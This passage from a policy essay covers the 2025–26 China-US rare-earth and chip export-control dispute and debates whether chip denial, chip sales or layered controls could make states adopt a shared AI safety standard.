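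In April 2025, after President Trump's tariff increases, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed an SUV plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan, and several European suppliers of car parts shut production lines. The controls disrupted production within weeks because factories keep small stocks of magnets, whereas a data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running with the ones it has.

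The United States responded in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. China then used its control over rare earths to get US restrictions eased. After talks in London in June, it agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in July. That month Washington also said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April, and the US commerce secretary linked this decision to the negotiations over magnets.

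The conflict grew in the autumn. BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. In October China added more rare earths to its list and claimed authority over products made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material, much like the American rule on foreign chip factories. It also said it would decide case by case on rare earths for making advanced chips. At the end of October Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new measures for a year.

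As that year ran out, China extended its suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington also extended the suspension of its ownership rule, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). A week later BIS issued the rule on rented chips, and Beijing responded with its threat of countermeasures. But Beijing evidently decided not to act on the threat yet. It then renewed a separate suspension, covering gallium, germanium and other minerals, until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

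A coalition could probably punish a small country over an AI standard without provoking Chinese retaliation, unless the country was close to China. If the target was China itself, carmakers in Japan, South Korea and Germany would be among the first to suffer, and the coalition needs the supply-chain links those three countries hold. The signatories in San Francisco recognised economic coercion as a problem but did not commit to compensating one another for it. China's power over rare earths will weaken as other countries open mines and magnet factories, which they have had more reason to do since 2025. Until then, the threat of retaliation gives the coalition's members a reason to make exceptions for China.

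### Whether to deny chips or sell them

American policymakers disagree about what to do with their country's lead in chips, and neither main position has much to do with a shared standard. Rhodium Group traces the dispute to different expectations about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Developers already use AI to write code and speed up chips. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near.

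Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls expect that whoever reaches full self-improvement first will gain a decisive lead. If progress then takes months instead of years, the country with more computing power gains the most, and every delay in tightening the controls gives up part of the American lead. Anthropic also believes the process is dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast American developers move. On this view, the United States can accept such limits only if China also slows down. Denying China chips would then allow time for safety work, including writing a standard.

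Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and his allies regard self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI development. They argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner, while continued sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They expect that dependence to give Washington leverage later.

Rhodium Group notes that both policies require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals first. Denial fails if the chips get through anyway, and a customer who can buy through a broker has little reason to value a licence.

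Pham and Scholten come closer to conditional access than either camp. They worry about a war over Taiwan rather than AI safety, and argue that China's need for foreign chip technology makes an attack less likely. Broad and inconsistent controls lead China to end that dependence sooner, without reliably holding the country back. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They concede that someone who thinks war is likely soon might prefer to keep the technological edge now. The same reasoning applies to AI self-improvement, where a shorter dangerous period makes the case for denying access stronger.

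The history of the dollar seems at first to support Nvidia's side. The United States gained power over payments by letting foreigners use dollars freely, not by keeping them from its rivals, and trade, loans and savings in dollars grew for decades. CSIS emphasises the 1974 arrangement with Saudi Arabia, which tied the oil trade to the dollar in exchange for American support. The arrangement was only one reason for the dollar's dominance, since the dollar also had the deepest financial markets, but it fits the pattern of dependence before coercion. Banks learned to fear the Treasury from the Banco Delta Asia case, 31 years after the arrangement.

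Chips differ from dollars in ways that weaken the parallel. A developer can keep the models it trains on Nvidia chips, and some of those models may help design better Chinese chips. Buyers are also more wary. Few governments in 1974 expected the dollar to be used against them, whereas Beijing held up its companies' H200s to avoid this kind of dependence. The United States also doesn't have three decades to wait if Anthropic is right about self-improvement.

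The case for denial fits the history of the dollar even less well. North Korea, already shut out of the dollar system, has little more to fear from it. Likewise, if the United States withholds every useful chip from China, it keeps China's developers short of computing power but has nothing left to threaten in a negotiation over safety rules. It could still offer to sell chips in exchange for compliance, but that would work only if China valued the chips and believed the sales would continue. China's treatment of the H200 casts doubt on both.

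### Controls at several layers

Chatham House thinks both camps attach too much importance to chips, because better algorithms and smaller models can make up for some missing hardware. It therefore recommends that the United States and its partners control three layers together: the computing power used for training, the questions users may send to frontier models, and access to frontier systems through the cloud. A country that got past one layer would still face the other two.

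A banned developer's chances of getting past each of the three layers would not be independent, because a shell company that hides its owner well enough to buy chips can probably also rent them and open an API account. If the developer had a 50 percent chance at each layer, it would therefore get past all three more often than the one time in eight that independence would imply. Open-weight models also let users avoid the controls on questions and cloud access entirely. Layers would help more against a developer that wants to train a frontier model, which needs a large amount of computing power, than against a ministry that wants to run Kimi K3.

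Chatham House adds that the layers work only if allied governments run them jointly, because evaders look for gaps between national rules. It also advises those governments not to rely on AI technologies they do not control, given how often Washington changes course, and to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states. The two recommendations conflict for Washington, which would lose some of its power to act alone. But they may be compatible if the aim is a shared standard, since Clayton and colleagues found that countries accept dependence more readily when the powerful state cannot exploit it freely. If Britain, Japan and France each ran part of the system, a country that met the standard would be less exposed to changes in US policy.

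### The countries that build the most dangerous systems

The most serious objection to all of these schemes is that the United States and China, whose developers build the most capable models, are the hardest states to coerce. No coalition could withhold chips or frontier models from the United States, which controls most of them. China is already cut off from the best chips and makes some chips of its own. Its developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, and it can halt car production on three continents.

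Defenders of the comparison with finance can reply that the FATF has the same limitation, as its reluctance to list Russia and its treatment of the United States suggest. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on finding out who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law to close the gap just over four years later, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's main requirement. Peer review had some influence on the FATF's strongest member, but nobody could punish it for the reversal.

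The FATF is still useful because criminals in large countries often rely on small countries. A drug trafficker in Chicago may hide money behind a company in the Caribbean, so pressure on the Caribbean government makes trafficking in Chicago less profitable. Belfield expects the same to be true of AI, and warns of "compute havens" that would attract developers by letting them train risky models without supervision. Such places would be easy to coerce because they would have to import practically all their chips from the coalition, and a data centre large enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Some of the most likely candidates, such as the United Arab Emirates, already belong to Pax Silica, so they would be easier to reach an agreement with but harder to penalise.

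So far, though, developers of frontier models have little need for a haven, because they do most of their work in countries that want them to succeed. If the United States and China adopted rules strict enough to be worth escaping, a threat to withhold chips from other countries could stop developers from moving abroad. Without such rules, developers could train the same models at home, so closing every haven would make little difference.
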